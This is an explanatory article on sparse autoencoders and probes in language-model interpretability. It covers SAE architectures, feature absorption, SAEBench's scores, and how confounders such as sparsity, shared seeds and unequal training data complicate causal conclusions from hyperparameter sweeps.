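# Hyperparameter sweeps as natural experiments on interpretability tools

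## What are sparse autoencoders, probes and hyperparameter sweeps?

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a neural network has learned by examining the numbers inside it as well as its outputs. Two common tools are sparse autoencoders and probes. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites a larger model's internal activity as a sum of a few directions, chosen from a large learned set. Researchers hope that a person can read each direction as one property of the text. A probe is a simple classifier that uses the same internal activity to detect a concept people have labelled in advance.

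Before training an SAE or a probe, researchers choose settings called hyperparameters, such as how large the SAE should be, how many directions it may use at once, and how tightly to constrain a probe's weights. A sweep is a set of training runs in which researchers vary these settings. The results from an SAE or a probe depend partly on the model being studied and partly on the hyperparameters, and sweeps are the main way to separate their effects.

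### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and converts each one into a list of numbers, which its layers update one after another. The list at a given layer is the token's activation. In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model used in many sparse autoencoder (SAE) experiments, each activation has 2,304 numbers. Researchers usually take activations from the residual stream, the shared channel that every layer reads from and adds to.

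Few of the entries, or neurons, are easy to label when read one at a time. An easy one might be large on the word "blue" and near zero elsewhere, and turning it up would push the output towards blue things. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, call a neuron polysemantic if it responds strongly to two distinct concepts and changing it affects the model's behaviour on both.

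One proposed cause is superposition, the idea that a model stores more features than it has dimensions. A space with 2,304 dimensions has at most 2,304 mutually perpendicular directions but far more that are nearly perpendicular. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart et al., 2023) explains that storing extra features this way helps a model only if each feature is rarely active, because overlapping directions interfere when many are active together. If the hypothesis holds, the units to look for are directions that run across many neurons, and a method that rebuilds each activation from a few directions might find them.

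Barez and colleagues point out that a model may represent a concept such as refusal in several layers and several forms, so a workable direction found this way may be only part of that representation.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Call the activation x, a list of n numbers. The SAE has M latents, where M is its width and is usually much larger than n. The encoder gives each latent a value:

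f = σ(Ex + b)

E is a matrix with one row of weights for each latent, and b holds one bias for each latent. Ex + b is therefore a list of M raw scores, the pre-activations. The activation function σ sets most of them to zero, and the list f holds what remains. A latent is active on a token when its value in f is above zero. The decoder then builds a reconstruction of the activation:

x̂ = Df + c

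D has one column for each latent, which is that latent's direction, and c is a constant offset. The reconstruction is thus the offset plus each active latent's direction multiplied by its value. The columns of D make up the dictionary. Training adjusts E, b, D and c over a very large number of activations to make this loss small:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

The squared-error term adds up the squared differences between the activation and its reconstruction. S(f) is a sparsity term, which grows as latents become more active, and the coefficient λ sets its weight relative to the squared error. Without some pressure towards sparsity, an SAE with more latents than dimensions could copy its input perfectly without explaining anything about it. In the original design, S(f) is the L1 norm, the sum of the latents' values.

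In a toy example, a model's activations have two entries and an SAE has three latents. The token "short" has the activation (4, 3). Each latent's encoder row equals its direction, every encoder bias is −0.5, the decoder offset is zero and λ is 1. The activation function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero.

| Latent | Direction | Pre-activation | Value after ReLU | Contribution |
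|---|---|---|---|---|
| "starts with S" | (1, 0) | 4 − 0.5 = 3.5 | 3.5 | (3.5, 0) |
| "short" | (0, 1) | 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 | 2.5 | (0, 2.5) |
| "is a number" | (−0.6, −0.8) | −4.8 − 0.5 = −5.3 | 0 | (0, 0) |

The contributions add up to (3.5, 2.5). Each entry is off by 0.5, so the squared error is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. The L1 term is 3.5 + 2.5 = 6, and the loss is 6.5. Two latents are active on this token. The SAE's L0 is the average number of active latents per token over many tokens.

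The SAE supplies only directions and values. People or other language models add the names in the table later, by looking at the text on which each latent is active. Many papers call latents "features" from the start, which assumes that the search for features has succeeded.

The toy SAE's latent values are also too small. Values of 4 and 3 would have reproduced the activation exactly, but the L1 term, and therefore the loss, would have been 7, which is worse than 6.5. This bias is called shrinkage, and much of the later design work was meant to remove it.

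### The main architectures

The design just described is the ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) split its encoder into two calculations, one that determines which latents are active and one that determines how large their values are. They apply the L1 penalty only to the first, so it no longer shrinks the values.

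*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduces the JumpReLU SAE, which gives each latent its own learned threshold. A pre-activation below the threshold becomes zero, and one above it passes through unchanged. With no bias and thresholds of 2, the toy latents would keep their full values of 4 and 3. The penalty depends on the number of active latents, not their size. Because that number changes in whole steps, it gives ordinary training no slope to follow, so training uses an approximate slope close to the threshold.

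TopK drops the penalty. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes an encoder that keeps the k largest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero. With k = 1, the toy SAE would keep only the "starts with S" latent.

That rule uses the same number of latents for a comma as for a dense technical term. BatchTopK, which Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) introduced in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens instead. With 100 tokens and k = 32, it keeps the 3,200 largest values in the batch, however they are distributed among the tokens. After training, a single fixed threshold replaces the batch rule, so that a token's result no longer depends on which other tokens are processed with it.

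Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, split the dictionary into a nested series, each dictionary containing the one before. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), each dictionary must reconstruct the activation using only its own latents. Because the smallest dictionary has few latents, it tends to learn general features, leaving finer ones to the latents added in the larger ones. The nesting is easy to combine with BatchTopK.

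An experimenter can set the number of active latents directly in a TopK or BatchTopK SAE. With a ReLU, Gated or JumpReLU SAE, the experimenter sets λ and measures L0 after training, so matching two SAEs on sparsity can take several trial runs. Without this matching, differences attributed to architecture may be due to sparsity.

### Feature splitting and feature absorption

Giving an SAE more latents can add new features, but it can also split existing features into narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. A small SAE may have one latent for "starts with S" where a wider one has two, one for capital S and one for lower-case s. Splitting is often harmless, because the two latents together still cover every word that the single one did.

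Feature absorption is a worse problem. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024), which introduced the term, describes a latent that appears to stand for "starts with S" but stays inactive on some words that start with S, such as "short". A more specific latent for "short" supplies the missing part of the "starts with S" direction instead.

The toy SAE shows why training would favour this. The word "short" always starts with S, so both latents are active on it and the penalty counts both. Training can lower the loss on this word by turning the "short" latent's direction to (0.8, 0.6), straight along the token's activation, and adjusting the encoder so that "starts with S" stays at zero. The "short" latent alone, with a value of 4.5, then gives a reconstruction of (3.6, 2.7). The squared error is 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25 and the loss is 4.75, down from 6.5. On "sun", with activation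 (4, 0), the "starts with S" latent is still active at 3.5, as before.

So the loss falls, the SAE becomes sparser, and the latent's label becomes wrong for one word. A reader who checked the latent on a dozen other words starting with S would miss the error. The same incentive exists wherever one feature implies another, as "pig" implies "mammal" and "red" implies "colour".

### Probes

To build a probe, the researcher first picks a concept, then collects labelled examples and trains a classifier to recognise the concept from activations. This is usually a linear probe, which multiplies each entry of the activation by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability with the logistic function. For "starts with S" in the toy model, weights of (2, 0) and a constant of −4 would work. The token "short" scores 2 × 4 − 4 = 4, which gives a probability of about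 98%. A token whose first entry is zero scores −4, which gives about 2%.

A k-sparse probe can use at most k inputs, which can be neurons or SAE latents. Besides k, a probe's settings include the layer, the token position (or an average over all tokens), the number of labelled examples and the penalty on large weights.

A probe is trained on labels, so it can find only properties that someone chose to label. An accurate probe shows that the information is present in the activation, but the model may never use it. Faithfulness is whether a tool's account matches what the model computes. To test it, a researcher has to change the activation and see whether the output changes as the account predicts.

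### The scores

No one has a list of the true features of a language model, so researchers judge SAEs by indirect scores. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) collected most of the common scores in *SAEBench*, a suite of evaluations.

Explained variance measures how well a sparse autoencoder reconstructs activations. It is one minus the ratio of the average squared error to the average squared distance of the activations from their mean. If those averages are 2 and 10, explained variance is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8.

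Loss recovered measures what the reconstruction does to the model. The evaluator runs the model three times: as it is, with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the activation, and with zeros in its place. Each run gives a cross-entropy loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. Then:

loss recovered = 1 − (loss with SAE − original loss) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

If the loss is 3.0 for the original model, 3.2 with the SAE and 11.0 with zeros, the result is 1 − 0.2/8 = 0.975. This is close to 1 because zeros are a very weak baseline. Even so, a rise from 3.0 to 3.2 means that the model typically gives the correct next token about 18% less probability than before.

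The autointerp score measures how readable a latent is. A language model reads text on which the latent is active and writes a description, which a language model then uses to predict where else the latent is active. In Cunningham and colleagues' procedure, the score is the correlation between predicted and actual values. In the SAEBench version, the model predicts only whether the latent is active on each of 14 passages, ten of them random, and the score is the share of correct answers. Answering "inactive" every time would score about 71% if none of the random passages activates the latent, so the useful range of scores is narrower than 0 to 100%.

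Sparse probing trains a k-sparse probe on the latents for a labelled concept such as a profession or a language. High accuracy at k = 1 means that a single latent comes close to capturing the concept. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) also describes a later variant, sae-probes, which uses 113 datasets instead of the standard version's five. This variant sets the probe's penalty by cross-validation, which tests candidate values on held-out parts of the training data.

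RAVEL tests whether someone can change one fact about an entity in a model without changing other facts about it. The evaluator copies selected latent values from the token "Tokyo" to the token "Paris", then continues the forward pass. The cause score measures how often the targeted fact changes, for example when the model's output places Paris in Japan. The isolation score measures how often other facts stay the same, for example when the output still gives French as the language of Paris. The disentanglement score is the average of the two.

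Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier deliberately trained on only male professors and female nurses, so it can use gender as a shortcut to profession. The evaluator zeroes the latents most closely tied to gender and tests the classifier on a balanced group. The SCR score is the share of the possible accuracy gain that this achieves. If accuracy rises from 60% to 75%, and a classifier trained directly on profession reaches 90%, the score is 15/30 = 0.5.

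Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) extends the idea to several classes. The evaluator trains a probe for each profession, then zeroes the latents most relevant to one of them. The score is the drop in that profession's probe accuracy minus the average drop in the others'. If the accountant probe loses 20 percentage points and the others lose 2 on average, the score is 0.18. SCR and TPP scores both depend on how many latents the evaluator zeroes, which can be anywhere from a handful to 500. Both also measure changes in a classifier's accuracy, not in the language model's output, so they test whether the dictionary separates concepts but provide little evidence about whether the model uses them that way.

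SAEBench also scores absorption and unlearning. Absorption is the share of a first-letter feature carried by latents other than the main ones. SAEBench reports one minus this share, so higher is better. The unlearning score measures how much the model's accuracy on hazardous biology questions falls when the evaluator sets related latents to negative values, provided the model keeps unrelated knowledge.

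### Seeds and sweeps

A variant is one combination of hyperparameters. For example, two architectures, three widths and four sparsity levels make 24 variants. If researchers train each variant three times, the sweep has 72 runs.

Researchers train the same variant more than once because training involves chance. The training seed is the number that fixes the random choices made during training, such as the initial weights and often the order of the data, so changing it produces a different SAE from the same recipe. The evaluation seed fixes the random choices made in scoring a finished SAE, such as which 1,000 latents the autointerp test samples or which examples train a probe. Changing this seed may change the score, even though the SAE is the same.

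Chanin varies the evaluation seed and the training seed separately. One experiment scores a single fixed SAE five times with fresh evaluation seeds, and another trains each of four variants from three training seeds. Rescoring a finished SAE takes fairly little compute and averages out the randomness in scoring, but only more training runs can show how much the results depend on the training seed.

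Suppose two SAEs are trained on the same language model, and the one with 16,000 latents contains a clean "starts with S" latent while the one with 65,000 does not. The difference could come from the width, a change in L0 that came with it, the training seed, or the way someone searched for the latent. A sweep is meant to show which choices change the tool's findings, and by how much.

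## When can a sweep show that a design choice causes a result?

A sweep can show that a setting causes a result when the runs being compared differ only in that setting, apart from chance. Researchers get closest to this by planning the sweep and training every run themselves, which makes it a controlled experiment. Often they instead analyse SAEs that someone else trained for another purpose. This is closer to a natural experiment, because the analyst did not assign the settings and has to work out what else varied with them.

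### Planned sweeps and public pools

In a fully crossed sweep, researchers train every combination of settings. In the earlier example, with two architectures, three widths and four sparsity levels, each architecture appears with the same twelve pairings of width and sparsity. If one architecture scores higher on average, it cannot be because it had more wide SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs for SAEBench in a planned sweep of this general kind.

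Random assignment matters less in a sweep than in a medical trial. Trials depend on it because patients differ before treatment begins. An SAE has no history before its training run, and whatever the experimenter holds fixed in the training code stays the same across runs.

Large suites of SAEs take a lot of compute to train, so many researchers rely on public ones. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes more than 2,000 JumpReLU SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models, using over 20% of the training compute of GPT-3. Google DeepMind wanted to give other researchers ready-made tools for every layer, and that aim determined which variants exist. For the 2B model, every layer has SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. Most of the other widths exist only at layer 12, and the widest, with about a million latents, exist only at layers 5, 12 and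 19.

Plotting score against width for the whole pool would therefore compare all layers at some widths with one middle layer at others. Training data also changes with width. The 16,000-latent SAEs were trained on 4 billion tokens, the million-latent ones on 16 billion and the rest on 8 billion. If the widest SAEs scored best, the cause could be their width, their extra data or their layers.

Some comparisons within the pool are much cleaner. SAEs with the same layer, location and width differ mainly in the sparsity coefficient λ, because Lieberum and colleagues used one learning rate and one batch size throughout. They also trained SAEs at six widths, from about 16,000 to 524,000 latents, with matching values of λ. By their token counts, though, the narrowest SAEs in this series were trained on half as much data as the others. The runs also didn't all use the same data in the same order,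 because they drew batches from a shared buffer at different speeds. This probably matters little, since the batches all came from the same distribution.

The successor suite, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), is closer to a planned experiment. It covers five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. For the residual stream at four layers of each model, it crosses four widths with three target L0s (10, 50 and 150), which makes twelve combinations. Only one of these has extra training seeds, so an analyst can measure chance variation there but has to assume it is similar in the other eleven.

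The suite also contains SAEs for the chat versions of the models. McDougall and colleagues made these by continuing to train the base models' SAEs, so a latent that appears in both sets may be left over from the first round of training. Comparing the new suite with the old one is harder still, because the language models, the sparsity penalty, the treatment of very frequently active latents and the use of Matryoshka training all changed. A better score for Gemma Scope 2 would not show which change was responsible.

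### The seed that all the Gemma Scope SAEs shared

Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, used Gemma Scope to ask whether features persist from one layer of a model to the next. They first rescaled the weights using each latent's JumpReLU threshold, because activations grow in later layers. They then matched latents at one layer one-to-one with latents at another, minimizing the total squared difference between paired latents' weights.

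The method seemed to work from about layer 10 of Gemma 2 2B onwards. A language model read the descriptions of paired latents and judged that many pairs had the same meaning, and the similarity remained substantial for about five layers. Balagansky and colleagues could also skip a layer and estimate its output from the paired latents, which made the model's predictions only slightly worse.

Paulo and Belrose (2025) then reported in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that every SAE in Gemma Scope had been initialised with the same random seed, which they had learned in personal communication with the DeepMind interpretability team. They concluded that the matches between layers probably depended on the shared seed.

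The SAEs that Balagansky and colleagues matched all had the same width and worked on activations of the same size, so the same seed would normally give them identical starting directions. For example, latent 7,000 at layer 19 would start with the same direction as latent 7,000 at layer 20. The two SAEs would then train on similar activations, because each layer only adds to the residual stream it receives. Paulo and Belrose's main finding is that SAEs with different seeds learn partly different features even from the same layer. A shared seed could remove some of that difference and make neighbouring layers look more alike than they would with independently trained SAEs.

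Balagansky and colleagues found that pairing latents by their position in the dictionary worked badly. This appears to count against the explanation, because pairing by position should have worked well if each latent had stayed close to its starting direction. But their method searches for the pairing with the smallest error, so it would beat pairing by position even if many latents had kept the same position. Counting the matched pairs that occupy the same position would be a better check. They also applied their method to SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, but they do not discuss how those SAEs were initialised, so this does not settle the question either.

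The matched features may be real even though the SAEs shared a seed. Each SAE still had to reconstruct the activations of its own layer, and the descriptions of many pairs agreed. But it is unknown how many matches would remain with independent seeds. Estimating that number would require training new SAEs, because statistical adjustment needs variation and the seed never varied in the original pool.

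In the same study, at least part of the apparent effect of depth was an effect of sparsity. The method found almost no latents with the same meaning in the model's first layers, which might suggest that early features change quickly. But the SAEs for layers 0 to 4 had L0s of 102, 108, 141, 59 and 125, while those for layers 5 to 24 all had L0s between 68 and 83. When Balagansky and colleagues chose SAEs with more similar L0s, the matched latents predicted the next layer's activations better.

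### How sparsity can reverse a comparison

A confounder is something that differs along with the setting under study and could itself explain the result. In this invented example, an analyst compares designs A and B in a public pool, where a higher score is better:

| | Score at L0 50 | Runs at L0 50 | Score at L0 300 | Runs at L0 300 | Mean of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design A | 0.30 | 8 | 0.42 | 2 | 0.324 |
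| Design B | 0.27 | 2 | 0.40 | 8 | 0.374 |

A's mean is (8 × 0.30 + 2 × 0.42) / 10 = 0.324, and B's is (2 × 0.27 + 8 × 0.40) / 10 = 0.374. B's mean is 0.05 higher, even though A scores higher at both sparsity levels. This happens because both designs score higher at L0 300, where B has eight of its ten runs and A has only two. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

Comparing the designs at each L0 level and then weighting the levels equally fixes this. A then averages 0.36 and B averages 0.335, so A leads by 0.025. A crossed sweep would have given this answer directly, because each design would have had the same number of runs at both L0 levels.

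This adjustment works only if both designs have runs at the same levels of the confounder. If every A run had an L0 of 50 and every B run had an L0 of 300, the analyst would have to guess how A would perform at 300. The adjustment also corrects only for recorded confounders. An analyst who did not know that A's runs had used twice as much training data as B's could match L0 perfectly and still reach the wrong conclusion.

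### Why matching on L0 is delicate

Researchers set L0 directly in a TopK SAE, but in an SAE with an L1 penalty, L0 results from training and depends on the width, the data and the seed as well as on λ. To compare the two at an L0 of 50, they therefore assign that value in the TopK SAE and try different penalties to reach it in the other.

The measured effect of a design choice depends on what "all else equal" holds fixed. Suppose a narrow SAE and a wide one, trained with the same λ, have L0s of 60 and 45 and explained variances of 0.80 and 0.81. If the experimenter lowers λ for the wide SAE until its L0 is also 60, its explained variance rises to 0.84. The extra width therefore raises explained variance by 0.01 at equal λ and by 0.04 at equal L0. Both figures are correct, but the first includes the change in sparsity caused by the extra width, while the second removes that change by adjusting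 λ. The second is more useful to someone limited to 60 active latents per token.

Choosing runs by their L0 can also let chance affect the comparison. A researcher might train ten SAEs of each design and keep the one with an L0 closest to 50, but the random variation in training that produced that L0 may also have affected its score. It is safer to train each design at several values of λ, with several seeds, plot score against L0, and compare the curves where their L0 ranges overlap. Lieberum and colleagues plot their SAEs of different widths this way, with the increase in the language model's loss on one axis and L0 on the other.

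McDougall and colleagues reduced the problem by changing the penalty. In place of a term that grows with every active latent, they used

λ × (2 / L*) × (L0 − L*)²

where L* is the target. The term is zero when L0 equals the target and grows when L0 is too high or too low. This brings L0 under much closer control, although it is still something to measure after training.

Even SAEs with exactly the same L0 match only in the average number of latents active per token. An L0 of 50 could mean that the same 50 latents are active on every token, or that different tokens activate different latents from a pool of thousands. Lieberum and colleagues found a cluster of extremely frequent latents in their JumpReLU SAEs, and note that other researchers had seen such a cluster with TopK but not with Gated SAEs. If frequent latents are harder to interpret, this difference could give a JumpReLU SAE and a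 Gated SAE with the same L0 different autointerp scores.

### Interactions, tuning and training budgets

Two settings interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. In the table above, A's lead is 0.03 at L0 50 and 0.02 at L0 300, which is a mild interaction. If B had led by 0.03 at L0 300, the average difference would have been zero, and an analyst might have concluded that the design made no difference, even though it mattered at both levels.

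Varying one setting at a time cannot show whether the effect of a design choice depends on another setting. A researcher who compares designs A and B only at the default L0, then varies L0 only for A, never sees how B behaves at other L0 values. A crossed sweep fills this gap by running every combination of settings, but the number of runs grows quickly. Seven settings with three values each require 2,187 runs.

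Unequal tuning is harder to spot because it can occur even when both designs use identical settings. Lieberum and colleagues ran sweeps across several layers and locations to choose the bandwidth, a setting that controls how JumpReLU's thresholds learn, and then used 0.001 for every SAE. If someone tuned JumpReLU with the same effort but trained a rival design with default settings, the comparison would measure the tuning along with the design. Giving both designs the same learning rate would not solve this if the rate suited one of them better. A fairer rule is to allow each design the same number of trial runs and choose its settings in the same way.

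Researchers also have to decide whether to equalise training data or compute. The compute needed to process a token grows roughly in proportion to an SAE's width. A million-latent SAE in Gemma Scope has 64 times as many latents as a 16,000-latent one and trained on four times as many tokens, so it used roughly 256 times as much compute. It would still have used 64 times as much if both had trained on the same number of tokens. If it had been limited to the smaller SAE's compute, it would have trained on only about 60 million tokens and would probably have been badly undertrained.

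Researchers can compare SAEs of different widths using equal data to learn what width does when compute is not the main constraint, or using equal compute to choose between a wide SAE and a long training run on a fixed budget. Gemma Scope's schedule keeps neither equal. This makes sense for a team that wants every released SAE to be usable, but it could hide an effect of width. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with different seeds overlap less when they are wider and more when they are trained longer, so giving wide SAEs more data would mask some of the drop in overlap caused by width.

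### Twelve thousand disentanglement models

Researchers ran large crossed sweeps before SAEs became popular. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) studied networks meant to give each underlying property of an image, such as an object's shape or colour, its own part of the representation. SAEs have a similar aim and also train without labels.

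Locatello and colleagues compared six training objectives. They combined each with six strengths of regularisation (the extra pressure towards disentanglement), 50 seeds and seven data sets, for a total of 12,600 models. Every model had the same basic architecture, optimiser, batch size and number of dimensions. The data sets were artificial, so the true properties of each image were known, and six metrics could score how well a model had separated them.

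They then asked how much of the variation in the scores each choice explained. For each data set, they first predicted a model's score from its objective alone, using the average score for that objective. This explained 37% of the variance on average. Predicting from the combination of objective and strength explained 59%. The remaining 41% was between models that differed only in their seeds, and a model with a poor setting often outscored one with a good setting because of its seed.

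So a paper that trained each method once could easily have ranked the methods wrongly, even if it controlled everything else. The design lets Locatello and colleagues attribute the variation to its sources, but the percentages depend on the range of strengths they tried. With a narrower range, strength would have explained less of the variation and the seed more. They also point out that they fixed the six values for each method in advance, so some methods might have done better with other values. Fixing the ranges beforehand limits the bias from tuning but doesn't remove it.

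The sweep also showed that good settings transfer poorly. Locatello and colleagues picked the setting with the best score for one seed and compared it with a randomly chosen model. With a new seed but the same data set and metric, the chosen setting did at least as well 80.7% of the time. This fell to 59.3% on a different data set, and to 54.9% when the metric also changed. The best regularisation strength evidently depends on the data.

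### Testing whether one measurement explains another

Researchers set the widths and penalties in a sweep, but they can only measure the autointerp scores that result. Testing whether one measured property explains another is therefore a different problem. A later study of 90 SAEs, for example, asked whether more interpretable dictionaries are better for steering a model. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) developed methods for this kind of question in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*.

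Jiang and colleagues studied the generalization gap, the difference between a network's error on new data and its error on its training data. Theorists had proposed many complexity measures, numbers computed from a trained network that should be higher when the gap is larger, and Jiang and colleagues tested about 40 of them. They trained image classifiers with every combination of seven hyperparameters, each with three possible values, which gave 2,187 networks. Repeats and a second data set brought the total to more than 10,000. They stopped training each network at the same training loss, because otherwise that loss alone would have helped to predict the gap. Stopping at a fixed loss is the counterpart of matching SAEs on L0, and it has a similar drawback, since they had to discard the networks that never reached the target.

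They began with Kendall's rank correlation. Take two networks, a and b, with complexity measures μ(a) and μ(b) and gaps g(a) and g(b). If the network with the higher measure also has the larger gap, the pair scores +1. If it has the smaller gap, the pair scores −1. Averaging over all pairs of networks gives

τ = average of sign(μ(a) − μ(b)) × sign(g(a) − g(b))

A value of 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and 0 means they are unrelated.

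The trouble is that a measure can earn a high τ by tracking a single influential hyperparameter. Here is an invented sweep of four networks:

| Depth | Dropout | Measure μ | Gap g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | Off | 1 | 12 |
| Shallow | On | 2 | 10 |
| Deep | Off | 3 | 22 |
| Deep | On | 4 | 20 |

Four of the six pairs combine a shallow network with a deep one, and the measure and the gap rank the networks in each of these pairs in the same order. They rank them in opposite orders in the other two pairs, where only dropout (randomly switching off units during training) differs. So τ = (4 − 2) / 6 ≈ 0.33, which is a respectable score even though the measure gets the effect of dropout wrong in both pairs that isolate it.

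The granulated Kendall coefficient, written Ψ, fixes this by comparing only networks that differ in one hyperparameter. For hyperparameter i, hold all the others at some combination of values, calculate τ within that small group, and average the result over all such combinations. This gives ψᵢ. Then average over the n hyperparameters:

Ψ = (ψ₁ + ψ₂ + … + ψₙ) / n

In the example, ψ is 1 for depth and −1 for dropout, so Ψ is 0. In the real sweep, each ψᵢ is an average over 3⁶ = 729 groups of three networks. Jiang and colleagues calculated that a measure that tracked depth perfectly and otherwise guessed at random would have scored 0.362 on τ but only 0.11 on Ψ. The Ψ score has to be low because a perfect result on one of the seven hyperparameters can contribute at most 1/7, or about 0.14.

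Ψ doesn't establish whether the measure affects the gap. Even when only depth changes, the change might raise the measure, which in turn raises the gap, or it might raise both separately. To tell these cases apart, Jiang and colleagues asked whether the measure still helps to predict the gap once some of the hyperparameters are known.

For a pair of networks, let V be the sign of the difference in the measure and W the sign of the difference in the gap. If V says nothing about W when the values u of a chosen set S of hyperparameters are known, then the probability of seeing both signs together is just the product of their separate probabilities: p(v, w | u) = p(v | u) × p(w | u). Conditional mutual information measures how far the data depart from that:

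I(V; W | S) = Σ p(u) Σ p(v, w | u) log [ p(v, w | u) / ( p(v | u) p(w | u) ) ]

The inner sum runs over the four combinations of signs and the outer sum over the values of the hyperparameters in S. When the two signs are independent, the fraction inside the logarithm is 1, so the whole expression is 0. Dividing by the remaining uncertainty about W puts the result on a scale from 0 to 1. Jiang and colleagues repeated the calculation for every S of up to two hyperparameters and kept the lowest value, so a measure scores well only if no such set can account for its link with the gap.

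In this sweep, a network's parameter count depends only on its depth and width, so it adds no information once both are known, and it scored 0.00 on the test. One measure of sharpness, which captures how easily small changes to the weights damage a network's performance, scored 0.054, while random guesses scored at most 0.0004. The sharpness measure also had a high Ψ of 0.516.

The test ignores direction. A measure based on the largest stretching factor of each layer had a Ψ of −0.434, which means it usually moved in the opposite direction to the gap, yet it scored 0.036 on this test. The test also holds at most two hyperparameters fixed at a time, partly to limit computation and partly because fixing all seven would leave no variation to study. A link that three hyperparameters produce together could therefore still pass. Jiang and colleagues also assumed that hyperparameters affect the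 gap only through some measurable property of the network. They called Ψ only a small step towards capturing causal relationships.

### Averages that hide failures

*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) objects to the averaging in Ψ. A measure that always predicts the right direction in nine comparisons and the wrong direction in the tenth has a Ψ of 0.8. That score looks excellent, but the tenth comparison disproves a theory meant to explain all ten.

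Dziugaite and colleagues therefore looked at each comparison separately. They call a pair of settings that differ in only one hyperparameter, such as a depth of 2 and a depth of 3, an environment. With ten seeds for each setting, an environment contains 100 pairs of networks. The sign-error is the share of these pairs for which the measure predicts the wrong direction. Averaged over the environments, the sign-error equals (1 − Ψ) / 2 when both use the same comparisons, so the average gives the same information as Ψ. They also reported the sign-error for the worst environment.

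In one study, researchers trained 10,000 networks, covering 1,000 combinations of learning rate, depth, width, data set and amount of training data, and tested 24 measures. Every measure was wrong for every pair of networks in at least one environment. Most predicted the effect of more training data well, but none was reliable for depth. One measure related to sharpness did well when depth rose from 3 to 4 but failed completely from 4 to 5. Averaging over depths would have produced one mediocre score and hidden this difference.

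Some apparent failures are only noise. If two networks have almost the same gap, a finite test set may put them in the wrong order, and no measure can predict that. Dziugaite and colleagues gave less weight to pairs with small differences, discarded pairs that differed too little to rank reliably, and dropped any environment with too little data left to judge. Of 4,000 environments in which only width changed, 328 remained, because width had so little effect on the gap that most pairs could not be ranked reliably. Jiang and colleagues had not filtered their comparisons this way.

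The worst case is a harsh standard because a measure's worst result can only get worse as researchers add environments. All 24 measures failed it, so it could not rank them. Dziugaite and colleagues therefore also reported the mean and the 90th percentile, and broke the results down by hyperparameter to find where each measure could be trusted. Researchers comparing SAE designs can similarly pair SAEs that differ only in design and set aside the pairs whose difference is within the noise. If design A beats design B on average, they can also list the layers, widths and sparsity levels at which A loses.

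Even a measure that passed in every environment might not be a cause. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of multiplying all the weights of a linear classifier by the same positive number. This changes the size of the weights, but the classifier makes the same decisions and the same errors. In ordinary training, the size of the weights may still predict the errors, because both depend on the data. We can see that the size has no effect of its own only by changing the weights directly.

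## Which training choices change a dictionary's scores?

Architecture, width and sparsity all change an SAE's scores, but a choice that raises one score often lowers another. The main evidence is the SAEBench sweep, in which Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs and scored them on eight tests: loss recovered, autointerp, absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL, SCR, TPP and unlearning.

### The design of the sweep

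The sweep covers seven architectures: ReLU, Gated, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and P-anneal. The Matryoshka design is built on BatchTopK, and P-anneal is a ReLU SAE whose penalty shifts during training from the L1 norm towards a count of active latents. Karvonen and colleagues trained each design with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 8 of the much smaller Pythia-160M. For each combination, they aimed for L0s of 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640. Designs that rely on a penalty often missed these targets, so the actual L0s range from about 20 to 1,000.

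Every run used 500 million tokens from the Pile, a large public text collection, in the same order and with the same learning rate. This removes several confounders in Gemma Scope, where the amount of training data and the choice of layers changed with width.

Each variant appears to have had only one training seed. Karvonen and colleagues describe no repeat runs, and *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), which rescored the whole suite, counts 252 SAEs, exactly one for each combination of 7 architectures, 3 widths, 2 models and 6 sparsity levels. *CE-Bench* (2025), another test of interpretability, used 36 of the widest Gemma SAEs from six architectures, which is also one per architecture at each sparsity level.

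A difference in score between two individual SAEs could come from their random seeds. It is better evidence that a training choice matters if it recurs at several L0s and widths, because each combination comes from a separate training run.

### The reconstruction-sparsity curve

Before SAEBench, researchers compared designs mainly by training each one at several sparsity levels and plotting loss recovered or explained variance against L0. The curve normally rises with L0 because more active latents can reproduce more of the activation. The design with the higher curve reconstructs better at the same sparsity, but if the curves cross, the better design depends on the L0.

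Cunningham and colleagues had only the ReLU design to study in 2023, and relied heavily on autointerp scores. A year later, in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao and colleagues used the curve of reconstruction against sparsity to argue for TopK, and trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4. They also evaluated SAEs with probes for 61 labelled tasks and measured how many of the model's outputs change when one latent is removed. Their scores generally improved with width, but SAEBench's results are more mixed.

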